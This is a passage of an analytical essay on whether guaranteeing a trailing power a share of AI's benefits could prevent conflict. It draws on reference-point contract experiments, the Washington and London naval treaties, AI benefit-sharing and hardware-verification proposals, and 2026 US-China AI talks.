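In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) offer the most developed theory of how an agreement changes what people feel entitled to. They assume that people feel entitled to at most the best outcome their contract allows. If they get less, they feel aggrieved and do their job less well in ways that no court could punish, which Hart and Moore call shading. Their example is a wedding caterer who delivers the food as promised but skimps on the cake's ingredients or refuses a last-minute request.

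In their model, someone who gets less than the contract's best outcome does the other side damage equal to the shortfall times θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agreement gives the trailing power between 42 and 50 points, depending on how well the rival's AI does, and θ is 0.5. If the trailing power gets 42, it falls 8 points short and does 4 points of damage, perhaps by delaying inspections that the agreement requires. If it gets 50, the rival has given up 8 points more than the minimum and does 4 points of damage in return. An agreement on exactly 42 would avoid both kinds of damage, but it couldn't adjust if AI turned out to be worth far more or less than expected.

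Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this with buyers and sellers in a laboratory. Each buyer chose either a contract with a fixed price or one with a price range, from which the buyer would later pick the final price. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Sellers could then deliver normal quality or pay 5 units extra to deliver low quality, which cost the buyer 40, so a purely selfish seller would always deliver normal quality.

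When production costs were low, as they were 80% of the time, sellers with a fixed price delivered normal quality in 94% of cases. Sellers with a price range did so in 75%, although buyers paid them more on average (51 units instead of 41). Sellers seem to have accepted a low price that the contract had fixed, but resented a higher one when the contract allowed the buyer to pay even more. Sabotage also declined when the researchers narrowed the range.

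The effect depended on the auction. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder repeated the experiment with 136 students in Zurich, but a computer drew the prices at random from the results of the earlier auctions and assigned the contracts to sellers by lot. The terms were much the same as before, but nobody had competed for them. The difference in sabotage between the two kinds of contract disappeared, and the researchers conclude that sellers no longer regarded the contract as a reference point.

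This suggests that a guaranteed share is less likely to seem fair if the leader dictates it. Students didn't accept the terms as fair when a computer had imposed them, and a government would presumably find it harder to accept terms set by its main rival. A trailing company is in a better position because it can often invite several leading companies to bid for a partnership, so that competition sets the terms, but China and the United States each have only one obvious counterpart. Other procedures, such as long negotiations between equals or a formula proposed by a neutral party, might make an agreement seem as legitimate, but these experiments didn't test them.

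Hart and Moore also recognise that people may compare their contract with other deals, and that such comparisons can interfere with it. In some cases, they find, it may be better to postpone making a contract. A trailing power that kept looking at its rival's 60 points would be making exactly this kind of comparison. On the other hand, the effect doesn't seem to need a perfectly rigid contract. It survived when the researchers allowed informal agreements and later renegotiation, according to Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*

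### An offer of permanent second place

Mellers and Yin's results suggest how an offer could backfire. Before the offer, the trailing power's leaders might have told themselves that being behind was temporary. If they read the 42 points as a promise that their country will always come second, the offer may well become their reference point, but they will feel bad about it, and people who feel bad about a sure thing are more likely to gamble.

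A fixed share also loses value to the trailing power if the rival keeps gaining. If the rival reaches 80 points and the trailing power still compares itself with the rival, it values its own 42 points at −55.3, down from −28.6 on the day it accepted the offer. It values an even chance of 80 or nothing at −53.2, so by the formulas it would now prefer to take the gamble, even though the rival has kept its promise.

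A share that grows with the rival's score would hold up better. The offer of 42 was 70% of the rival's 60 points, so if the rival reached 80, the trailing power would get 56. It would value that at −36.9 and easily turn down the larger gamble. It would still feel further behind than when it signed, because the gap would have grown from 18 points to 24.

The terms could also leave the trailing power free to improve. If they guarantee it at least 42 points and let it earn more by ordinary means, they don't commit it to second place. But a leader is likely to want to limit what the trailing power builds, and the tighter the limit, the more the guarantee looks like a ceiling.

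### Why the leader may not want to pay

The leader also has a reference point, and if it counts from its current 60 points, giving up two of them is a loss worth −4.1. Livneh, an Israeli lawyer, describes the general problem that each side counts its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains, so each can feel that it is giving more than it gets, even when the concessions are equal.

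The leader gives up two points in exchange for a lower risk. Suppose that without a deal it faces a 10% chance of losing 20 points to sabotage or an accident, an average loss of 2. With plain probabilities, this risk is worth −3.1, so the leader would rather accept it than give up the two points. With weighted probabilities, the risk is worth −5.3, so the leader would rather give them up. Whether it makes the offer may therefore depend on whether it sees the guarantee as a concession or as insurance.

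Livneh recommends asking the other side to give up part of a gain rather than accept a loss. If the leader expects to rise from 60 points to 80 and still measures gains from 60, giving up two of the 20 new points lowers its value by 1.2, less than a third of the drop from losing two existing points. So the leader should find it easier to promise a share of what AI will bring than a share of what it already has. This advantage disappears once the leader regards all 80 points as its own, which is a reason to agree on the share early.

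His other main recommendation is to make concessions that cancel a particular loss completely, because a gain of a given size is worth most just below the reference point. A leader that can't close the whole gap might therefore get more from fully restoring one thing the trailing power has lost, such as the right to buy a certain kind of chip, than from spreading the same effort over several.

### A promise that might be broken

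Unless the trailing power trusts the rival's promise, the offer is itself a gamble. Suppose the trailing power ends up with 20 points if the rival breaks its word. The table shows the share it would have to be promised to give up the even gamble, if it measures gains and losses from 60 points.

| Chance that the rival breaks its promise | Share needed, plain probabilities | Share needed, weighted probabilities |
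|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 43.7 |
| 10% | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 25% | 48.5 | 52.6 |

Without probability weighting, a 1% chance that the leader will betray the deal is enough to make the trailing power refuse a share of 42. Weighting further raises the share it demands, because it treats a 10% chance of the worst outcome as if it were 17%. The leader can reduce that demand by delivering part of the share in advance, since the trailing power doesn't have to trust the leader for anything it already holds.

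The main obstacle is the leader's incentive to break its promise, rather than psychology. Powell's argument about shifting power applies directly to a guarantee, since the leader has less reason to keep its promise as it grows stronger. Moving the reference point doesn't solve this, and it may make a later betrayal more dangerous. If a power has come to regard 42 points as its own and the leader cuts its share to 35, it is in the loss domain again, and below the 36.1-point threshold at which it starts to gamble.

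### When the two sides' claims do not fit together

Whether any offer would be acceptable to both sides depends on each side's reference point. The table applies the four kinds of reference point from *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* to a fixed total of 100 points, of which the trailing power has 40 and its rival 60. The table assumes that these shares reflect each side's power, so claims based on power are the same as claims based on the status quo.

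| Trailing power counts from | Rival counts from | Sum of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Its power (40) | Its power (60) | 100 |
| An equal share (50) | An equal share (50) | 100 |
| Its power (40) | An equal share (50) | 90 |
| An equal share (50) | Its power (60) | 110 |
| Everything (100) | Everything (100) | 200 |

When the claims add up to more than 100, any division leaves at least one side with a loss. This can happen even if both sides think they are being reasonable, as in the fourth row.

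In Maresca's model, when two sides each claim everything, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. He proves that this can happen whatever the odds of winning, as long as fighting does the sides little enough harm. This is worrying for AI, because launching a cyberattack that nobody can trace could do the attacker very little harm. He also notes that a model in which both sides simply like risk would give similar results.

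His fuller model allows any pair of reference points. As the biases become stronger, the worst deal that each side would accept moves towards its own reference point. If the two sides' claims conflict, strong enough biases leave no deal that both would accept. Compatible claims make a deal more likely but don't guarantee it. In one example, one side claims nothing and the other claims 90% of the prize. They still can't agree at some odds, but only if the biases are much stronger than the 1992 estimates.

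In the model, an offer that lowered the trailing power's reference point could also make a deal possible. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a conflict that costs each of them 0.1, as in Maresca's earlier example, and both have the 1992 exponent, loss aversion and weighting of losses. If both take the whole prize as their reference point, the trailing power wants at least 55% and the rival will give up at most 45%, so no deal is possible. If the trailing power's reference point falls to 40% while the rival's stays at the whole prize, the trailing power will accept as little as about 31%. Any share for the trailing power between 31% and 45% would then satisfy both.

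Maresca suggests preventing conflict by changing reference points, which he argues may sometimes work better than sharing information. But he takes the reference points as given and doesn't explain how anyone could change them. His model and the one in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* both assume that two sides with opposite interests divide a fixed prize and that a war has one winner. They also treat each state as a single person who chooses as prospect theory describes. AI could make the prize much larger, which might let both sides get what they claim. It could also destroy the prize, and neither model includes that possibility.

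Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, tries to explain where reference points come from. He treats them as expectations, which people form from experience and from how others have fared, and assumes that each side can influence the other's expectations but not its own. He finds that there is always exactly one deal that both sides expect and that neither could improve for itself by changing what the other expects.

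The more loss-averse side does worse in this deal. If two otherwise identical sides divide 100 points and would get nothing without a deal, equal loss aversion gives each of them 50. If one side weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and the other weighs them no more heavily than gains, the first side gets only 31. A strongly loss-averse trailing power could therefore accept a smaller share than a less loss-averse one would.

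Shalev's bargainers always reach a deal because his model includes loss aversion but not diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting, which remove the bargaining range in Maresca's model. Shalev also shows that when the same two sides bargain repeatedly, their expectations and the deals they reach converge. That would favour a guarantee that both sides renew regularly over one they settle once, provided neither expects the race to end before the next round.

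## Guaranteed shares in practice: naval ratios and AI proposals

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, gave five naval powers a guarantee of this kind for almost 15 years. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. Japan's share was three-fifths of America's, and the treaty barred the United States from shrinking that share by building more ships. It also stopped the United States from adding to its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and set similar limits on Hong Kong and several Japanese islands.

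### The two Katōs

Much of the Japanese navy wanted 70% of American tonnage, because its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and Japan could expect to hold out. At 60%, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong.

Sadao Asada's history of the navy, *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), describes how two admirals in the Japanese delegation clashed over the ratio. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60%, but Katō Kanji (no relation), the chief naval adviser, wanted to hold out for 70%.

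The minister compared the offer with what would happen without a treaty. Japan was trying to build a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the navy already took about a third of the government's budget. The United States was building 16 such ships and could afford many more. He also thought Japan could not fight the United States, because no other country could lend it the money for a war. The finance ministry had good reason to agree with him, since naval spending fell by about half over the next few years.

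Katō Kanji compared the offer with the 70% that the navy's plans required. On the day Japan accepted it, a witness saw him in tears and heard him declare that for him the war with America had begun.

| Compared with | Whose comparison | Value of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Katō Tomosaburō, if he expected a race to leave Japan there | +8 |
| 70% | Katō Kanji | −17 |
| 100% | Officers who demanded parity in 1934 | −58 |

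The values come from the 1992 value function, with one point for each percentage point of the American fleet. The 50% is an invented figure for what the minister feared.

Katō Tomosaburō settled the argument because he outranked Katō Kanji, and he became prime minister a few months later. But he died in 1923, while Katō Kanji rose to command the Combined Fleet, the navy's main force. Katō Kanji tried to make up for the missing ships with harsh training. During a night exercise in August 1927, cruisers struck two destroyers and sank one, and about 120 sailors died. The navy also put money into cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. The guarantee stopped the battleship race, but the officers who saw it as a loss kept taking risks in areas it did not restrict.

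### From 70% to parity

The powers met again in London in 1930 to limit the smaller ships. The Japanese navy made three demands: 70% of the American total, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The treaty gave it this:

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
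| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan missed its overall target by 1,290 tons, less than the weight of one of its new destroyers. It missed its heavy cruiser target by 17,600 tons, or nearly two ships, but the United States agreed to build the last few American cruisers slowly enough to keep Japan above 70% until the next conference.

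The reaction was much angrier than in 1922, although the ratio was better. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, resigned in protest. Opponents accused Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi of violating the emperor's right to command the armed forces by overruling the navy's staff. In November 1930 a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year.

If the navy had grown used to 60%, an overall share of almost 70% should have looked like a gain, but after eight years it still used 70% as its reference point. Part of the anger, though, was about an ordinary loss from Japan's current position. Nothing had limited the number of heavy cruisers before 1930, and the 108,400 tons covered only the 12 that Japan already had or was building. The treaty made Japan stop while the United States caught up and overtook it.

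The way Japan got its original ratio also began to look worse in 1931, when Herbert Yardley, a former American codebreaker, published a book revealing that his office had read Japan's telegrams during the Washington conference. The American negotiators had therefore known that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed. The book sold very well in Japan, where the ratio was already unpopular. People resent terms more when they think the process was unfair, as the laboratory experiments on contracts also suggest.

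In 1933 and 1934 Japan's navy minister, Mineo Ōsumi, forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. Japan then asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for itself, Britain and the United States. When the others refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of another London conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

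Japan's demand had risen from 70% to 100%, the opposite of adapting to a loss. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who presented it in London, reportedly thought privately that the old ratio suited Japan because it limited the Americans. The faction that had won control of the navy compared Japan's position with parity, but other officers and politicians never did.

### Why the ratio broke down

Some of the men who demanded parity knew that Washington would refuse. The demand gave them a respectable way to leave a treaty they already disliked, so it is weak evidence of what they felt they had lost.

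They also had military reasons to leave the treaty. The United States had built well below its limits for years, so Japan's actual ratio was better than the one in the treaty. That ratio was about to get worse, because in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limits. Japan was also planning the Yamato class, battleships far larger than the treaty allowed. Its navy expected the Americans to be slow to match them, because ships that size could not pass through the Panama Canal.

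Politics outside the navy pushed the same way. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 it announced it was leaving the League of Nations over the criticism that followed. Naval officers had murdered another prime minister in 1932. The government now had less reason to cooperate with Britain and the United States, and fewer politicians were willing to defend cooperation in public.

The United States, the stronger side, kept its promise and never exceeded its battleship limit or fortified Guam while the treaty lasted. Japan, which had received the guarantee, withdrew, and by 1941 its own planners expected a far worse ratio than the treaty had promised. So the breakdown doesn't fit Powell's argument that a rising power cannot be trusted to keep its word. It fits a loss frame better, but naval officers' interest in bigger budgets and faster promotion would also explain much of it.

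### A share of abundance

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI start from how large those benefits could be. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A Pareto improvement makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a future in which such an improvement makes almost everyone enormously better off. He argued that if AI multiplies the world's wealth many times over, each group has far more to gain from reaching that future safely than from taking the others' share.

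Suppose AI multiplies the index a hundredfold, so that the trailing power's 40 points become 4,000 and its rival's 60 become 6,000. The trailing power could fight for all 10,000, but would return to 40 if it lost. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to it, as economists often assume, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 83%. Under the 1992 value function, counting from 40, the threshold is only 44%, or about 55% with weighted probabilities. A power that compared average outcomes would need 40%. Drexler's case therefore depends on extra wealth losing its appeal much faster, as wealth grows, than it does in the 1992 formulas, which come from choices about small sums. His assumption is probably the better one for fortunes this large.

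Abundance looks like a gain if the trailing power compares it with its current position, past parity or any target it has set itself. If it compares itself with its rival, the result depends on the measure, because the gap grows from 20 points to 2,000 while the ratio stays at two to three. A government that thinks in ratios, as Japan's navy did, would see no change, while one that counts the difference would feel much further behind.

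Drexler argues that a good deal exists, but he does not say who would own what or who would guarantee it. The proposals that follow are attempts to supply those terms.

### A share of the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The obligation grows as profits rise relative to world output. In one illustrative scale, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

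Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year and one company's profits equal 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. The company would owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits and about $30 for every person alive. If its profits were 0.1% of world output ($120 billion) or less, it would owe nothing. Very few companies have ever earned more than that in a year, so the promise costs little to make now, which is much of its appeal.

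Humanity in general would hold this share through a fund that the proposal does not specify, and a contract enforceable in the company's home courts would back it. Anyone who compares the share with what they have now would see it as a gain. But it offers little to a state that fears a rival's weapons, and the rival's government could change the law that makes the contract binding.

OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change as a company grows. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and everything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the caps and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The new stake may be worth more than the old claim, which would have paid out only if the company had been spectacularly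 successful. But the company, its investors and two state attorneys general negotiated the change, and the public that was supposed to benefit took no part in the talks.

### Sharing with countries

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for AI, such as computing power, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. The leading states and companies would share mainly with low- and middle-income countries, perhaps through an international body. The reasons for sharing include supporting economic development and letting countries make their own technological choices, but also winning their cooperation on safety.

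The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model for that last exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a claim to help with it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a similar bargain, in which the United States and its allies would share the benefits of AI with countries that accept common safety rules. A leader might hesitate to make such a bargain because the resources that would most reassure a trailing power are often ones it could use against the leader. The nuclear precedent shows the risk of sharing. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States.

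For a poor country with no AI industry, almost any share is a gain. China already has laboratories, chip factories and its own plan to lead, so it would compare an offer with what it expects to build for itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which great powers slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they rate its risk of war as high. They give benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression as examples of what might turn such a standoff into a verified agreement, but they present this as a research question and don't say what the benefits would be.

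### A share of the company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would operate under rules set by their host government, with stronger corporate governance and perhaps international agreements to protect foreign investors. Company law and the host government would guarantee the shares. Bostrom argues that this model would be easier to start than a secret national project like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN, because it uses existing institutions.

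Unlike the other shares, this one must be bought, so a country that can't pay gets nothing. In return, its value grows with the leader's success, while a fixed promise stays the same. Suppose a single American company is about to carry the rival from 60 points to 80, and the trailing power owns a tenth of it. Leaving aside what the shares cost, the trailing power ends up with 42 points and its rival with 78, a gap of 36 instead of 40. To stop the gap from widening at all, the trailing power would need to own half of the company.

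Shares in a rival's AI companies look like a gain relative to the current position, especially to a power that expects to fall behind, because they pay most when the rival does best. They work like insurance against losing the race, but that insurance fails in a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Beijing would consider that before putting a large part of its wealth into American AI companies.

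### What each guarantee protects

A government may want a guarantee because it fears being poor, or because it fears being attacked or coerced. Some forms of guarantee address the fear of attack or coercion much better than others.

| Guarantee | Protects income | Protects security | How the leader could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Well | Poorly | Stop paying |
| Computing power | Well | Partly, and better once the chips have arrived | Stop sales, or disable the chips remotely |
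| Model access | Well | Partly, if the model runs on the recipient's own machines | Switch off the service, or withhold newer models |
| Veto | Poorly | Best, as long as it works | Build systems that the veto doesn't reach |
| Ownership | Well | Poorly | Freeze the shares |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the security side in the most detail. It describes hypothetical AI chips with a second, secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that broke an agreement.

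AI proposals include guarantees about the balance of power and guarantees about sovereignty. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps one state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computing power that goes into a model, sharing leading models, or moving all frontier work into a joint international project. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader can pull ahead but promises that its AI won't undermine other states' security, in particular their nuclear deterrents.

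Caps on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but algorithms would keep improving, and whoever had more computing power overall could use it to improve them faster. Japan's switch from battleships to cruisers after 1922 is a close parallel. Caps on what a model can do would be more robust, but they would require capability tests that no developer could cheat.

Under the simplest veto, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use it often. They intend it to let the lagging states bargain for a slowdown or for shared technology, and they compare it to the standoff that Hendrycks and his co-authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with less risk of explosions. Unlike money, a veto can also hold the rival back as well as improve the trailing power's own position, which makes it attractive to a power that measures its position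 against its rival's trajectory.

Balance-of-power guarantees would require the leader to give up much more than a sovereignty guarantee would. Aarne and Petrie call them "a big ask", since most require a state to renounce a technological advantage or hand it over. A sovereignty guarantee directly addresses the fear of attack, but it would do nothing for a power that minds being second. It would also be extremely hard to check over the long term, because a new way of destroying nuclear forces might come out of almost any laboratory in the leader's country.

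### Checking a promise after the leader has pulled away

Battleships were easy to count. Each took years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners could often see, and the Washington treaty operated without inspectors. But after Japan's naval treaty obligations ended, workers in Nagasaki hid the battleship Musashi behind curtains of sisal rope while they built it. An AI model is much easier to hide than a battleship, but the data centres used to train the largest models are not.

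Aarne and Petrie would therefore watch the chips, from the factory onwards. Representatives of each bloc would be present during production, and inspectors would take apart a random sample. If they tested one chip in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 doctored chips would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that they tested:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

The chance of detection is over 99% if 5,000 chips are doctored, but 0.1% if one is. The method is therefore good at catching a secret attempt to break the training rules and build a better model, which needs many chips, but poor at catching the theft of a model, which might need only one.

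Neither side would trust a security processor that the other had made. One solution is to put two in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. In 2025 Beijing complained that Nvidia's H20 chip had security flaws, which suggests how much suspicion such a design would have to overcome.

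Detecting a breach is useful only if somebody can punish it. When the leader has far outgrown everyone else, threats of sanctions or retaliation weaken, and so does any guarantee that rests on them. Aarne and Petrie propose building enforcement into the hardware, so that the chips block violations whether or not anyone could punish their owner. They suggest, for instance, that the leader could irrevocably install a model on other states' secure chips. The recipients could use the model in private but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards.

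This would make a promise about today's model very hard to break, but it wouldn't bind the leader to share the next one. A leader with enough factories could also build new chips without the locks, and a much more capable AI might find a way through the tamper-proofing. The trailing power is safest relying on what depends least on the leader's continued consent. That includes the chips and models it already has and, if Fearon is right that even very advanced AI would not make them useless, its own nuclear weapons.

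### The US–China talks

The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said they would cover "risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a similar account from China's foreign ministry. Neither account mentions dividing the benefits.

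Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the US lead in AI with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The experts VOA interviewed expected a system for reporting incidents rather than technological cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up. A country that expects to catch up will probably see a fixed share as less than it would get anyway.

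In November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

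The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation. Bessent announced it on television on 20 November, and it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. If both sides kept to it, it would reduce the danger of machines starting a war by accident, but China would remain just as far behind in AI.

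Washington was meanwhile reducing the one share it does offer, licensed access to chips. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Bessent saw few orders for it. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told leaders in Shenzhen the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he would be unlikely to accept an international body to guarantee anyone's share.

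China has been making its own offers to countries further behind. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which lists "shared benefit" among its principles, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. China also promised developing countries several cooperation centres and 5,000 training and research places over five years, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. If the 29 founders alone split the places evenly, each would get about 34 a year.

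Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and has proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such offers are gains for the recipients, and free models are hard to take back once downloaded. The offers may also bring China recognition as a leader in spreading AI while its best models remain behind America's.
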